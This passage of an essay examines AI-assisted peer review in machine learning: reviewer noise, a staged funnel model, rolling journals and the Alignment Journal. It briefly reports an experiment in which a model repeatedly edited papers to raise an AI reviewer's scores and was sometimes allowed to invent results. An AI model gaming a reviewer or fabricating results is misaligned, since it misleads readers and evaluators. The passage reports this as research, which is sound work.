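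On a scale from 1 to 5, the best combination of model and instructions missed the average human score by 0.65 points, compared with 0.68 for giving every paper a 2.5. When four of the models reviewed each paper three times with the same instructions, at least one score differed for 40.5% of papers. Averaging over many comparisons, as in *APRES*, would hide much of that variation.

Hatzel and colleagues also had a model review a paper, edit it in response and repeat this ten times. With only cosmetic edits allowed, 36% of the scores rose and 22% fell. But when the same model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% rose and 28% fell. Scores therefore rose for only about nine more papers in every hundred with editing than without it. The effect was larger for papers that human committees had rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

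Allowing the model to invent results didn't raise scores further, perhaps because it seldom invented any. Real authors might gain less, because in this test the same model did the editing and the reviewing. But they might gain more with practice, especially if a conference announced which model it used.

In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) argues that waiting for an AI reviewer nobody can game is pointless, because people will try to game any automated signal that directs attention. Hullman would let AI check basic integrity, such as plagiarism, fake citations and missing code, but considers judging scientific value a separate task. AI could check whether a result survives small changes in the analysis, but a result can survive because every version of the analysis contains the same mistake. Promising ideas can also fail reasonable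 tests at first. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for example, was simpler than its rival but initially less accurate.

### Checking soundness and leaving importance to readers

Wilder, a NeurIPS area chair, would divide reviewing in a similar way. Language models would certify that a paper is sound, a task he believes they already do better than the average conference reviewer. Other models, each trained on one researcher's preferences, would then recommend papers, and anyone could subscribe to the recommendations they found useful.

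Certificates should be cheap and could be more consistent than human reviews. They would be better evidence of correctness than a NeurIPS acceptance, since NeurIPS reviewers may not have checked the proofs. But they would help less in finding the best papers. If 70% of papers earned a certificate, a certified paper's chance of being in the top quarter would be at most 36%, compared with 25% for all papers. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of the present system, an accepted paper's chance is 63%.

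The recommendations are meant to fill that gap by reflecting many tastes instead of one. Wilder expects them to help less famous authors, because a model can read far more papers than a person can. That could work, but nobody has tested the whole system. People may subscribe mostly to the proxies of famous researchers, and authors would then write for those few. An employer would also have to decide whose recommendations to count.

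#### Journals that accept papers all year

Rolling journals review papers independently of the conference calendar. Papers from three such journals can also be presented at NeurIPS, which chose 88 in 2026, with 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics* (NeurIPS, 2026). A paper can therefore have both a journal's review and a conference audience, but 88 is only about 1% of the 9,112 items ELLIS counted at NeurIPS that year.

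A rolling schedule doesn't solve the shortage of reviewers. In a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Hullman says that TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19 days. TMLR has announced that it will limit submissions per author, as some conferences have.

A smaller journal can specialise. The Alignment Journal, which covers research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, began by inviting papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. According to *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope* (2026), it judges papers on correctness, insight and value. To count as valuable, a paper must deserve to be next on the reading list of at least a few people in the field. This standard is more demanding than a check for soundness, and it suits theoretical work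 that doesn't improve a benchmark score.

It also gives up one of the protections of conference review. Authors must post a preprint under their names before they submit, and reviewers can nominate themselves for papers that interest them. Self-nomination should attract people who know the subject, but it could also attract the authors' friends, since many people in the field already know each other. NeurIPS reduced the influence of reviewers' bids for a related reason. The journal publishes reviewers' names by default when it accepts a paper, as *An alignment journal features and policies* explains, which is one safeguard. Editors could also choose at least one reviewer from outside the field.

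### The staged funnel

Arbuzov and colleagues would keep the conference but change how it spends reviewers' time. At present, NeurIPS gives hopeless papers about as many full reviews as outstanding ones. Their "staged funnel" would handle 1,000 submissions like this:

1. An AI check turns back the 200 papers least ready for review, looking at clarity and basic soundness but not at the idea.
2. Authors of other submissions rank short summaries in sets of ten. Twenty people rank each paper, and the best 300 go forward.
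3. Three people read each of the 300 in full, check that it delivers what its summary promised and help to decide the final order. The conference accepts 245.

A set of ten summaries takes about an hour to rank, so the second step takes 1,600 hours. The third step takes 1,800 hours, at two hours per full review. Together, the two steps take 3.4 hours per submission, compared with 6 when every paper gets three full reviews.

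In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, the same researchers estimate that the funnel would have taken 87 working years for ICLR 2027, compared with 188 for the conference's first round of reviews. That paper allows three hours per full review, which works out to 4.3 hours for each of 40,458 submissions. The estimate excludes the half hour authors would spend correcting each AI-drafted summary. Including it would add about ten years, leaving the total still well below 188.

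The simulated funnel also selects better. With reviewers as noisy as those at NeurIPS, 81% of accepted papers belong in the top quarter, compared with 63% under the current process. A rerun would accept 73% of the same papers instead of about half, so an acceptance would be considerably better evidence for an employer. With the noisier judgments of ICLR 2027, the funnel finds 76% of the best quarter, compared with 57% for three full reviews.

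These results depend on the assumption that someone who spends six minutes on a summary judges a paper about as well as someone who reads all of it. That assumption seems optimistic, but even if the rankings are three times as noisy as a full review, the funnel accepts 86% of papers between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% today.

A real system of this kind, at the ALMA observatory in Chile, provides some support. Astronomers who apply for telescope time there rank one another's short proposals in sets of ten. Over five rounds and more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings varied about as much as panel members' independent scores had. But ALMA hid applicants' names when it introduced the system, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Judging a telescope proposal, which is a plan, may also need less detail than judging a finished proof.

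Gaming is a bigger worry, because authors would be ranking their competitors and could gain by placing strong papers low. A conference could reduce this by having people rank only papers that don't compete with theirs, and by comparing each person's rankings with everyone else's, though that comparison could also punish people for having unusual opinions. Arbuzov and colleagues have not tested any of these defences.

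Authors would also lose out, because 700 of every 1,000 submissions would get no written review from a person. Their authors would get a report from the AI and, if the paper passed the first check, would also learn how highly readers had ranked its summary.

### Randomness as protection for unusual ideas

Most of these designs treat disagreement between committees as a fault. But Wilder likes the "sheer randomness" of the current process, because it gives very different ideas a real chance of acceptance. He also thinks it leaves researchers freer to follow their own taste, since there is less point in tailoring their work to such an unpredictable process. Cortes and Lawrence welcome some inconsistency between committees for a similar reason.

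The bell-curve model shows roughly how much protection noise provides. Suppose reviewers as a group consider a paper exactly average, and each conference accepts a quarter of submissions. With three reviewers per paper and committees whose scores correlate at 0.55, the paper has a 16% chance of acceptance at each conference and a 40% chance within three attempts. With ten reviewers, those chances fall to 6% and 18%. If every conference used the same highly consistent language model, a paper that failed once would almost always fail again.

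The staged funnel would also reduce this protection. In the simulations, papers in the bottom half of readers' shared opinion have a 5% chance of acceptance today and a 0.3% chance in the funnel. That is an improvement if readers are right about those papers, but any they misjudge would have almost no chance of getting in by luck. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that twenty quick rankings might favour work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute.

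But noise in reviewing helps an average paper just as much as a neglected breakthrough, and there are probably many more average papers. Hullman shares Raffel's worry that noisier reviewing invites weaker submissions. She and Wilder could both be right, if researchers put less effort into pleasing reviewers but submit more papers.

Wilder's evidence is also thin. He compares machine learning with fields such as economics, where prominent researchers control reviewing more closely, but he bases the comparison on conversations with people in those fields. A conference that wanted to protect unusual ideas could do so more openly by ranking most papers as accurately as possible and choosing a few of the rest by lot.

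The argument that conferences should stay noisy for the good of the field supports the critics on hiring. If conferences do stay noisy, a single acceptance or rejection will remain weak evidence about a candidate, and employers should treat it that way.

### What authors and readers get besides a verdict

Review also gives authors comments on their work. Stanton finds conference feedback somewhat helpful for explaining an idea better and almost useless for coming up with a better one. Authors no longer need a conference for that kind of help, since an AI review costs less than a dollar. In the AAAI survey, people preferred AI reviews for suggestions about both presentation and research design. The case for human review therefore depends mainly on the reviewers' judgment, at least where authors can use a good AI system.

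Conference deadlines make people finish their work. Even the Alignment Journal, which accepts papers all year, may choose its best papers in batches, partly to create useful deadlines. But deadlines also push authors to submit work before it is ready, and thousands of papers then need reviewers in the same few weeks. Stanton would get rid of "toxic high-stakes deadlines". Journals with occasional prizes or special issues might keep some of the benefit with less rush.

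Peer review also sets a minimum standard for readers who can't judge a paper themselves. Committees keep out most weak work, as the 5% figure for the bottom half suggests. But the standard weakens when authors resubmit, since a paper with a 5% chance of acceptance at each conference has a 14% chance of getting in within three attempts. Automated checks may soon test correctness better than reviewers do.

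Some critics would abolish review before publication. A reader's comment under Hullman's blog post quotes a 2021 paper by Heesen and Bright, who conclude that doing so would have positive or neutral effects wherever the evidence allows a reasonably confident judgment. Readers would then decide which papers deserved attention. Judging by the bioRxiv and medRxiv figures, most papers would probably get no public criticism. To address this, Lorig proposes that a small group of editors request a minimum number of reviews for every paper. That would bring back much of the work of peer review, but employers would have no acceptances to count.
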